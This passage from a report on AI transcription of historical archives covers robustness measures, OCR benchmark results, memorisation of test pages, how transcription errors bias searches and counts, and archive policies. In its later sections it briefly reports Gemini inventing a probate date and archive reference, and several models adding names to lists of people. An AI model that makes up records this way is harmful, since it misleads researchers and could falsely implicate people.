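A developer may concede that a benchmark looks nothing like an archive and still call a model robust, meaning that it stays accurate when the material changes. To test such a claim, researchers have to separate robustness from general ability, because a model that does better on ordinary material usually does better on unfamiliar material too. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that its ordinary test score predicts:

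ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the predicted accuracy. To find it, researchers run many standard models on both tests and fit a straight line to the logarithms of their odds of being right:

log(β / (1 − β)) = w · log(acc₁ / (1 − acc₁)) + b

Suppose the line for some shift has w = 1 and b = log ½, so the shift halves the odds of a right answer. The table applies this shift to two models whose accuracies come from an example by Taori and colleagues.

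| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Odds of a right answer | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Predicted odds under the shift | 2 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Predicted accuracy | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| Actual accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness | +8.3 points | −5.8 points |

Model A is much more robust, but Model B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted material, and an archive should care about accuracy. Robustness and accuracy can diverge widely. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool them). These models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than comparable models without that training.

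### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

The same study contains the best evidence for relying on benchmarks. Across 78 standard classifiers, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under natural shifts with an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the ImageNet benchmark, and 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not raise a model's accuracy under these shifts above what its ordinary accuracy predicted. Some models trained on much more data did exceed the prediction, but by at most about two percentage points.

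Something similar is true of documents in olmOCR-Bench. The table shows Poznanski and colleagues' results for nine systems, with each system's overall score beside its score on the historical letters.

| System | Overall | Old scans |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra OCR | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| Infinity-Parser 7B | 82.5% | 47.9% |
| olmOCR 2 | 82.4% | 47.7% |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 80.0% | 37.8% |
| Marker | 76.1% | 33.5% |
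| DeepSeek-OCR | 75.7% | 33.3% |
| MinerU 2.5.4 | 75.2% | 33.7% |
| Mistral OCR | 72.0% | 29.3% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 69.5% | 40.9% |

The order is almost the same in both columns except for Nanonets, which comes last overall but fourth on the old scans. It fell furthest behind on the tests for headers and footers, where it passed only 32%, so much of its low overall score comes from keeping text that an archive might want. The agreement between the columns is slightly overstated because the overall score includes the old scans. Even so, the overall leader would have been a reasonable choice for someone who needed a system for old American letters.

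The overall score was a good guide to which system was best, but not to how accurate that system would be. A reader could not have predicted 50% on the letters from a score of 83%. Predicting that gap requires a line like Taori and colleagues', fitted to results for many models on the shifted material itself. Taori and colleagues had such results for photographs, but an archive of Gothic court records would first have to transcribe a sample of its pages, and it could then test the models directly on that sample.

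The size of the shift between datasets also matters. ImageNetV2 contains new pictures of the same kinds of things as ImageNet, and the letters in olmOCR-Bench are mostly in English, but the language, script and abbreviations all change between IAM and HORAE. IAM also barely separates current systems. Most score within three points of one another, and such small differences can predict very little.

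### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP looked like an exception to the rule that models stay close to the line. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lost about six. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five differences from earlier models that might explain the smaller loss: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training objective.

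Earlier experiments had already ruled out the number of training images as the source of CLIP's robustness. Training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues used Flickr to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both fell on roughly the same line, so learning from language had not made the first model more robust. Prompts and the training objective also made little or no difference. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images.

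Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) questioned how much robustness there was to explain. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ordinary test used pictures from YFCC.

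The contradiction arises because a model does relatively badly on an ordinary test that does not match its training data. Its low score leads to a low prediction, and its result under the shift then looks surprisingly good. Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict from two ordinary tests at once, one for each set of training data:

log(β / (1 − β)) = w₁ · log(x / (1 − x)) + w₂ · log(y / (1 − y)) + b

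Here x and y are the model's accuracies on the two tests. In a comparison of models trained on ImageNet with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one shifted test fell from 3.9 points to 0.6 under the new measure. CLIP's advantage also shrank.

CHURRO's results in METATR fit this explanation. Of the eight systems in the earlier table, it has the highest CER on IAM but the third lowest on HORAE. This is probably because its developers fine-tuned it on historical pages, and medieval prayer books are closer to those than modern handwriting is. Whether a document is unfamiliar depends on the model as well as the document, so anyone who treats IAM as the ordinary test could mistake the effect of this training for remarkable robustness.

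These studies tested image classifiers that are now several years old, and nobody has repeated them with current models on archival pages. Their shared result, still the most useful one for archives, is that robustness to one shift mostly reflects the training data and so doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Training on varied web pictures helped CLIP with new photographs and sketches but did not teach it cataloguers' terms, as museum searches for "featherwork" showed. Similarly, the yearbook classifiers' training data did not prepare them for later decades.

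### Whether the model has seen the answers

A benchmark made of historical documents avoids the problem of coverage, but a model may have trained on the test page itself, on the same text in a printed edition, or on other pages from the same collection. Libraries and editors publish transcripts of their best-known documents online, where developers can collect them as training data.

A model that has memorized a famous letter can supply a faded word without reading it, so it will score better on that letter than on an unpublished one in the same hand. Suppose a third of a benchmark's pages contain memorized texts, and the model transcribes them with a character error rate (CER) of 1%. If its CER on unfamiliar pages is 10%, its CER on the whole benchmark will be 7%.

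Memory of known texts may have helped Gemini on HORAE. Books of hours consist largely of psalms and standard prayers, which exist in many copies on the web, and a generative model can draw on its memory of them far more than a conventional recogniser can. Such memory cannot explain Gemini's lead on the French parish records, because few of those entries would be available in print. But the entries follow set formulas, which a language model can also learn.

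The training data of olmOCR 2 are public, so outsiders can check them for overlap with olmOCR-Bench. According to the dataset card for *olmOCR-mix-1025*, the training set includes 9,891 pages from the Library of Congress and 9,828 from the US National Archives, all with human transcripts cleaned up by a language model. The old scans in the benchmark also come from the Library of Congress and had human transcripts. When Poznanski and colleagues built the benchmark, they removed documents whose URLs appeared in their first training set. The Library of Congress transcripts were added to the training data later, so that check could not have covered them.

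The overlap in sources does not seem to have raised the score much. Poznanski and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on the old and new datasets. The model trained on the old dataset passed 43.9% of the tests on old scans, and the model trained on the new dataset passed 45.6%. With 526 tests, a difference of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. The datasets differ in other ways too, but if the second model had memorised many of the test pages, the difference should have been larger.

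Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison for Gemini, Claude or GPT, so some doubt remains about Humphries and Leddy's English results. Researchers can test for memorization indirectly. They can give the model the opening words of a document without the image and see whether it continues correctly, or compare its transcripts of published and unpublished pages by the same writer. They can also change a word in the image and check whether the transcript has the altered word or the published one. If the model writes the published word, it predicted it instead of reading it from the image, though a common phrase could produce the same result without any memory of the document.

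### What a local test has to add

A high benchmark score is evidence that a model does well on documents like those in the benchmark, when scored by the benchmark's rules. Scores also help an archive shortlist models if the benchmark covers varied material and the scores differ by more than chance. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that scores on a modern and a historical benchmark together are better than either alone. These scores do not give an archive the error rate for its own collection, so Boillet and colleagues recommend testing models on documents that match those the archive wants to transcribe.

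The pages for such a test should be unpublished, so that the models cannot have seen their transcripts. Choosing them at random keeps staff from favouring the legible ones. If the collection contains several kinds of document, such as letters and account books, each needs its own sample, because a good average can hide a complete failure on one of them. The models should receive whole pages, as they will in use. The archive also has to decide before scoring whether headers, abbreviations and crossed-out words belong in the transcript. Otherwise it may reject the model that best follows the archive's policy.

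The number of pages depends on how much the error rate varies from page to page. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the 95% margin of error for the average CER is roughly:

margin = 1.96 · 10 / √n

| Pages tested | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±6.2 points |
| 50 | ±2.8 points |
| 200 | ±1.4 points |

Choosing between two models takes fewer test pages if both transcribe the same pages. Pages that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, so the difference between their scores varies less from page to page than the scores themselves.

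Detecting rare but serious errors, such as an invented name or a missing death, requires a much larger sample. If an archive checks 100 random pages and finds no such errors, they could still occur on as many as 3% of pages.

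## Effects on historical research and archives

Historians usually search a large digitised collection for a word, count how often something occurs, or look people up in a database, rather than read the collection from beginning to end. An error in the transcript can therefore change a historian's conclusion even if the historian never sees the mistranscribed page.

*A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025) compared how 19th-century American newspapers used the words "slave" and "servant". It gives the example of OCR misreading "slave" as "slove", an occurrence that searches and word counts for "slave" would then miss. If "servant" survived OCR more often, the newspapers would seem to have favoured the euphemism more than they did. To reduce this problem, the study used a model to find words with similar spellings, and people then decided which were OCR errors. This works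 for "slove", but not if a vision-language model (VLM) writes a real word such as "stave", because some occurrences of "stave" are correct.

### Searching imperfect transcripts

An exact search finds a word only if every letter is right. If errors affect letters independently, the chance of this is:

P(word intact) = (1 − e)^L

Here e is the character error rate (CER) and L is the number of letters in the word. At a CER of 5%, the formula predicts that 86% of three-letter words and 60% of ten-letter words will be transcribed correctly. The actual share is usually higher because errors cluster in difficult passages.

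Even a poor transcript can be enough to find a document. *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition* (Cohen, 2025) includes a Transkribus transcript of an 1850 letter by the mathematician George Boole. It turns "All goes in the usual monotonous way" into "Ale gres in the usual Monotonous way", and "go out to tea" into "go out letter". A search for "monotonous" would find the letter, but a search for "tea" would not.

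Approximate search, which allows a few wrong letters, works better for long words and phrases. Changing one letter can turn "tea" into "sea" or "ten", but "monotonous" with two wrong letters still resembles no other English word. In tests on Greek papyri, *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* found that searches for 10 to 12 letters still worked at a character error rate (CER) of 20%, but searches for three to six letters worked only up to 3%. When the system ranked documents by how few edits separated them from the query, the share of relevant documents in the first 20 results fell from 92% at a CER of 5% to 51% at a CER of 30%. BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching terms, was perfect on clean text but found only 29% at a CER of 30%. Its settings had been chosen on clean text, so a library should tune its search engine on transcripts with as many errors as its own.

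*Revise* (2026) cites four studies from 2003 to 2025 that found OCR errors substantially reduce retrieval performance. Misspellings distort the word counts that search engines use to rank results. Searching by meaning can help, since an embedding of a whole passage depends less on any one word. *TRACE* (2026) combined this method with BM25 in a system for digital archives. The two methods' top 20 results had an average overlap of 0.19, or about six shared documents. Of the relevant documents that the combined search found, 28.8% came from only one method.

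A better transcript does not always lead to much better answers. Konstantinidis and colleagues used 384 questions to test an archive search system in which a language model answers from retrieved passages. Correcting the OCR text beforehand raised the relevance of the retrieved passages from 75.4% to 78.0%, but raised the correctness of the answers only from 61.4% to 62.6%. Language models can often interpret misspelt passages, so correction may help mainly by making the passages easier to find.

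### How uneven errors create false trends

Let T be the true number of mentions of a subject in a period, and r the share of them that the transcript gets right. If the transcript adds no false mentions, a search will find about:

C = r · T

When r is the same in two periods, it cancels out of the comparison between them. When r changes, the count can rise or fall even though T stays the same.

In the invented example below, newspapers mention cholera 1,000 times in every decade, but later issues are easier for the OCR program to read.

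| Decade | True mentions | Share read correctly | Mentions found | Mentions found if the share were always 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | about 800 |
| 1860s | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | about 800 |
| 1870s | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | about 800 |
| 1880s | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | about 800 |

A historian using the uneven transcripts would conclude that interest in cholera grew by half. If errors were spread evenly across the decades, the counts would be too low but show no trend, and chance would usually change them by no more than 25 in either direction. Dividing by the total number of words in each decade does not remove the false trend, because the total still includes misread words.

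OCR errors are often unevenly distributed. *Tracking the Consumption Junction* (2019) excluded Dutch newspapers from before the 20th century because they contain many more errors, then assumed that errors were evenly spread within the period it studied. *Digital interfaces of historical newspapers* (2020) found that OCR quality in ANNO, Austria's online newspaper archive, varied enormously from one newspaper to another between 1938 and 1945. It therefore studied return migration using only the *Illustrierte Kronen Zeitung*, whose OCR quality stayed roughly constant from 1905 to 1944. The resulting trend is more trustworthy but describes only one newspaper.

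*Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) states that OCR was likely to miss more events in a newspaper's early years, when the scans were poorer, and assumes that these misses did not depend on how many people had died, how or where. If that assumption holds, the misses don't bias comparisons between kinds of death in the same year, but an early rise in the total could still come from better scans.

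A researcher can correct for uneven errors by checking a sample of mentions from each decade. The sample has to come from the page images, because the transcript leaves some mentions out. If the transcript has 60 of 100 sampled mentions from the 1850s, then a transcript count of 600 for that decade is corrected to 600 / 0.6, or 1,000. The margin of error is wide, from about 860 to 1,190, but the estimate is precise enough to show that the apparent rise may be false.

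Errors that occur at the same rate throughout a collection can also mislead researchers. If 90% of writers in one decade spell "musick" with a k, and a model modernises a fifth of these spellings, only 72% will have the k in the transcript. The change to "music" will then seem further advanced than it was. Random errors can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another could sign their names. If a model gets this wrong for a random tenth of people in each group, the figures become 58% and 42%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 16.

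Comparisons between groups are especially risky when one group's records are harder to read. Suppose two groups of 1,000 prisoners each have 100 deaths, but clerks recorded the first group's deaths in the main entry and the second's in the margin. If the model misses 5% of the first group's deaths and 30% of the second's, the database will show 95 deaths in the first group and 70 in the second. This could happen with the Havana registers, where Sanjurjo found that the model left out marginal notes and deaths. Similarly, the poor OCR of Black newspapers that Beyene and Dancy describe could make the newspapers' writers seem less active than they were.

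### Names and numbers in databases

Names and identity numbers are often harder to transcribe than the surrounding text. Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026), in *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, marked 5,209 names, dates, places, organisations and identifiers in the 175 public pages from Uruguay's dictatorship. They tested 17 systems and counted how many of these items appeared exactly in each transcript. The table shows a selection of the results, with CERs calculated over all the characters in the collection, so they differ from the page averages given earlier.

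| System | CER | All items found exactly | People's names found exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surya-OCR | 8.2% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 9.8% | 85.4% | 84.9% |
| PP-OCRv5 | 10.7% | 48.3% | 33.2% |
| DocTR | 10.8% | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 13.0% | 59.4% | 41.1% |
| Chandra-OCR 2 | 14.6% | 73.1% | 59.0% |

Surya had the lowest character error rate (CER), but an exact search of its transcripts would miss almost half the mentions of people. Chandra had a much higher CER, but the same search of its transcripts would find more of them. CER penalises text in the wrong order, but a search can still find a name in that text.

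Some of the missed items are easy to recover. DocTR often got accented vowels and the letter ñ wrong, and it rose from thirteenth place to fourth when Mariño and colleagues allowed two wrong characters. Many search engines already ignore accents. But a search that allowed two errors in an identity number would also return other people's numbers.

People who appear only once in a collection are the most likely to be missed entirely. If Qwen misses 15% of name mentions, and each miss is independent, it will miss every mention of someone who appears three times in about 0.3% of cases. For Surya, the figures are 47% and 10%.

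The more facts a database needs about each person, the more likely an entry is to contain an error. *Gemini as Transcriber?* cites a test on a plantation's 1930s tourist register, in which a customised version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, misread 12% of dates, 27% of names and 36% of locations. If these errors were independent, only 41% of entries would have all three right. The real share is probably higher because difficult entries tend to contain several errors. Even a single wrong field can prevent a match. In *Enriching Historical Records* (2025), which used OCR to add to a database of people, the software read "Leiden" as "Lden". A search for people connected with Leiden would miss that entry unless someone corrected it.

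### What cheap transcription has made possible

Historians can now use sources that were too large to transcribe by hand. *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain’s vast historic shipping trade* (University of Southampton, 2026) describes how researchers scanned about 100,000 pages of port books, the handwritten customs records of English trade from 1565 onwards. The resulting database covers the ships, routes and goods of hundreds of thousands of voyages. It shows that most of Britain's overseas trade was with Europe rather than the colonies.

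The team trained its software on the handwriting of different port officials and on changes in spelling, which should reduce differences in accuracy between decades. Staff still had to check the results by hand. The announcement gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether distant ports, whose names are less familiar, were missed more often than European ones. If they were, Europe's share would be too high, though only a large imbalance would reverse a clear majority.

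The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes even larger projects, in which AI is helping people read collections that include 10 million Hebrew pages and 14,600 Latin pages from Notre Dame. Small projects benefit too. Active History's *AI and Collaboration* (2026), a series by three Canadian researchers, includes a piece on how a language model helped with a study of Saskatchewan's smallest settlements.

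The price of transcription has fallen to about one US cent a page for English handwriting with Gemini 3 Pro, and to about 13 cents a page for the German patent register, which student assistants would have transcribed for roughly €26 a page. *Unlocking the Archives* (2024) had already found general models to be about 50 times faster than specialised software, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Checking a transcript now costs more than producing it. At the German minimum wage, resolving the seven or so differences between the models' transcripts of each page would cost about 12 euro cents, roughly ten times as much as the Gemini transcript. Checking every line against the image would cost far more.

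Most archives also have to pay for scanning. The US National Archives has put more than 455 million digitised pages online out of 13.5 billion, or about 3% (Minturn, 2026, *Gamechanger*). Transcribing the online pages at one cent each would cost about $4.6 million. Someone would have to photograph the other 13 billion before a model could read them.

Minturn also describes a trial at the University of Virginia in January 2026, in which dozens of library staff tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on 15 difficult items spanning 600 years. Almost every group rated Gemini best, and all rated Copilot poorly. Copilot got every name wrong in the daybooks of the Richmond Police Guard from 1834–1843. It was also the tool the university licensed and offered free to everyone. The staff did not calculate error rates, and one librarian wondered how much of ChatGPT's output for a page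 from the Koran came from the page and how much from its training data. But the trial suggests that people who use whatever their employer provides may get far worse results than those reported in published tests of the best models.

### Dependence on companies

Cheap transcription can make archives dependent on a supplier. According to Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), Transkribus charges for credits after the first 50, and customers can train a model on their own documents but cannot move it to another platform. The post argues that libraries and archives should share the work of running open models so they can keep control of their data.

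It also argues that OCR models now differ in important ways besides accuracy. Hunyuan-OCR, for example, gives the position of each word, so a search can highlight the word on the page image, which makes errors easier to notice. But in Mariño and colleagues' tests, Hunyuan-OCR found only 45.5% of people's names exactly, and highlighting cannot help when the search misses a name.

Open models are also the only practical choice for records as sensitive as the Uruguayan files, but the best one may be slow. On Mariño and colleagues' equipment, Qwen 3.6 took 53.9 seconds per page and DocTR took 0.57. At those speeds, one machine would need about five years to process the Uruguayan archive's three million pages with Qwen, and about 20 days with DocTR. An archive could run DocTR on everything and Qwen on the files most likely to name victims, but searches would miss more of the people named in the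 remaining files.

### Policies on machine transcripts

Volunteers in the Library of Congress's By the People programme completed more than a million transcriptions of its documents over seven years (Library of Congress, 2026). In *Can volunteers use AI to create transcriptions?*, updated in July 2026, the Library allows volunteers to paste in AI-generated text but requires them to check it thoroughly. The Library warns that anyone who uses AI because they cannot read the handwriting probably cannot check the result either.

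The library also says in its guidance that AI is usually worse than people at transcribing, especially with historical handwriting. That conflicts with the results for Gemini 3 Pro on English letters, but the library does not name the models or give error rates. Volunteers may also be using weaker tools, as the Virginia trial suggests. The library's other reason is that it wants the public to read the documents closely and learn to decipher them. Producing more text is not its main aim, so this reason does not depend on how accurate AI is.

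The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) labels machine-made content in its catalogue. NARA's *Attribution Type* covers transcripts, tags and translations. In one example, the pension file of Aaron Burr, the former US vice president, has machine-made tags including "Divorce" and "Continental Army". The example does not name the model that produced them.

Ridge (2026), in *Documenting AI-created/enhanced records in catalogues/metadata/displays?*, recommends recording the tool and its version, which would help an archive decide which transcripts to redo. Ridge asked colleagues in the field whether a shared standard existed, and the one whose answer appears in the post knew of none. Gallica, the digital library of France's national library, shows readers OCR error rates, which help historians judge how far to trust a search. Software from the company Axiell records the source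 of each name it links to a database, along with a confidence score and the time, which helps cataloguers find and remove particular mistakes.

The page image should remain the record, and the transcript should serve as a way to find it. NARA's website displays machine-generated text beside the image, so readers can compare the two. But *search without evidence* found that NARA's data interface, which researchers use to download records in bulk, returned an 1865 pardon application without its machine-generated text. That text still appeared to affect which records a search returned. A researcher working from the downloaded data could not see why a record had matched or estimate how many others the search had missed.

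Elsewhere, policies on AI are still in development. The National Archives of Australia hopes to finish trials of AI for transcription and description by the end of 2026, according to the iTnews article *National Archives identifies four "areas of interest" for AI*. In the UK, *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026) calls for a coordinated national strategy on AI in government archives, led by The National Archives.

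Archives also have to decide whether AI companies may train on their collections. *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) proposes the rule "No access without control". Under this rule, when material cannot later be removed from a model, the archive would grant access only if it kept real control and the model preserved information about where the material came from.

### Catalogue descriptions written by machines

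Many archival records have little or no description, so archives are testing models that can write one. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) has used a language model to tag about two million digital records for visitors to its museum. It is also piloting software that fills in catalogue descriptions and summarises documents. The National Archives in the UK has investigated short summaries for its online catalogue, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Archives*.

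The Library of Congress has published accuracy figures, though for e-books rather than archival records. Its *Exploring Computational Description* reports that, in experiments from 2022 to 2024, models were about 85% accurate for titles, authors and identifiers, but 50% or lower for subjects, genres and dates. Saccucci and Potter (2025), in *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*, report a best result of 99% for titles and authors, but less than 50% for subjects and genres. The library requires 95% accuracy before software can create records without review, so it is developing tools that suggest terms to cataloguers.

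Newer models would probably do better, but a box of letters may lack the title and author that an e-book usually includes. A wrong subject heading can keep researchers from finding a document, just as a misread word can. An archive with no description may still benefit from an imperfect one if it is labeled so that staff can find and replace it later.

A catalogue also protects users against invented records. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors* describes how Gemini gave a family historian a probate date of 24 March 1652 for the will of Francis Beaton and a reference at The National Archives. Gemini had made up these details without consulting the catalogue. NARA plans a chat interface for its own records. If every answer linked to a catalogue entry and an image, users could catch this kind of error, though they would still not know about relevant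 records the system missed.

### When a transcript is good enough

Cohen argues that tools like Gemini should now be able to make most digitised handwriting searchable and readable. *Gemini as Transcriber?*, written by an editor, is equally positive about the tool but concludes that a "good enough" transcript does not meet the standard of a documentary edition. Both can be right, because they are judging transcripts for different purposes.

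A transcript is worth publishing for search if it helps people find documents they would otherwise miss. The alternative is usually no transcript, so even one with a CER of 10% can be useful, especially for long phrases. Cohen's claim is sound for legible English letters but too optimistic for material such as early modern German records, on which the leading models still got about half the characters wrong. The main danger is that users treat an empty search result as proof that a document does not exist.

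Researchers can work statistically with text that contains many errors if they know how the errors are distributed. Transcripts with a steady character error rate (CER) of 8% may be better for measuring a trend than transcripts whose CER falls from 6% to 1% over the period. To check this, researchers need hand-checked samples from every decade and group in the comparison.

Scholarly editions need the exact words, spelling and punctuation because few readers will check the manuscript. The Taylor and Fillmore editors read each letter against the original at least four times, using at least two people. They would let Gemini write the first draft but keep every later stage, so Gemini would save them little time. This standard is reasonable for an edition that scholars may use for a century, but it should not keep millions of other pages from becoming searchable.

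Evidence of human rights abuses needs different standards for searching and for making accusations. An investigator looking for a victim's name needs a system that misses as few mentions as possible, and can discard false matches by checking the images. A published list of suspects, however, must contain no false names. Gardella et al. found that several VLMs added people to lists in the Uruguayan files, and Mariño and colleagues' measure does not penalise this because it only counts how many real names the transcript keeps. A high score is therefore a good reason to use Qwen 3.6 to find pages, but not to treat its transcript as proof. Someone should check every name against the image before using it to support an accusation, and no one should tell a family that the files do not mention a relative only because a search found nothing.

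### Repeating research after a model changes

A company can change or withdraw a commercial model after a historian has used it. Other researchers can then still check the historian's counts if the transcripts survive, but they cannot use the same model to transcribe those pages again or to transcribe new ones. Even a model that is still available may give a different result when run again. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, received two very different scores in one week.

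Changing models partway through a project can also create a false trend. In the cholera example, the same rise would appear if the newspapers were equally legible in every decade but the archive had used a better model for each successive decade. Historians could not discover this if the catalogue did not record which model produced each transcript.

Retranscribing the whole collection with one model would remove most of this problem, and at one cent a page, a million pages would cost $10,000. But it would overwrite human corrections unless the archive stored them separately. It would also change search results, so a historian who cites the number of matches should give the date and keep a copy of the text. For long-running editions, *Gemini as Transcriber?* warns that changing systems frequently takes time away from editing and can make one volume inconsistent with the next.

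In *Documenting AI Use in Humanities Research*, Huvila argues that researchers should record how people used an AI system as well as its technical details. For a transcription project, this would include the prompt, model version, settings and date, along with who checked the output and what they changed. Keeping the images, the unedited output and a hand-checked sample would let later researchers run a new model on the same pages and compare its errors with those of the original. If the model is open, the archive can store it too, which makes an exact repeat much more likely.
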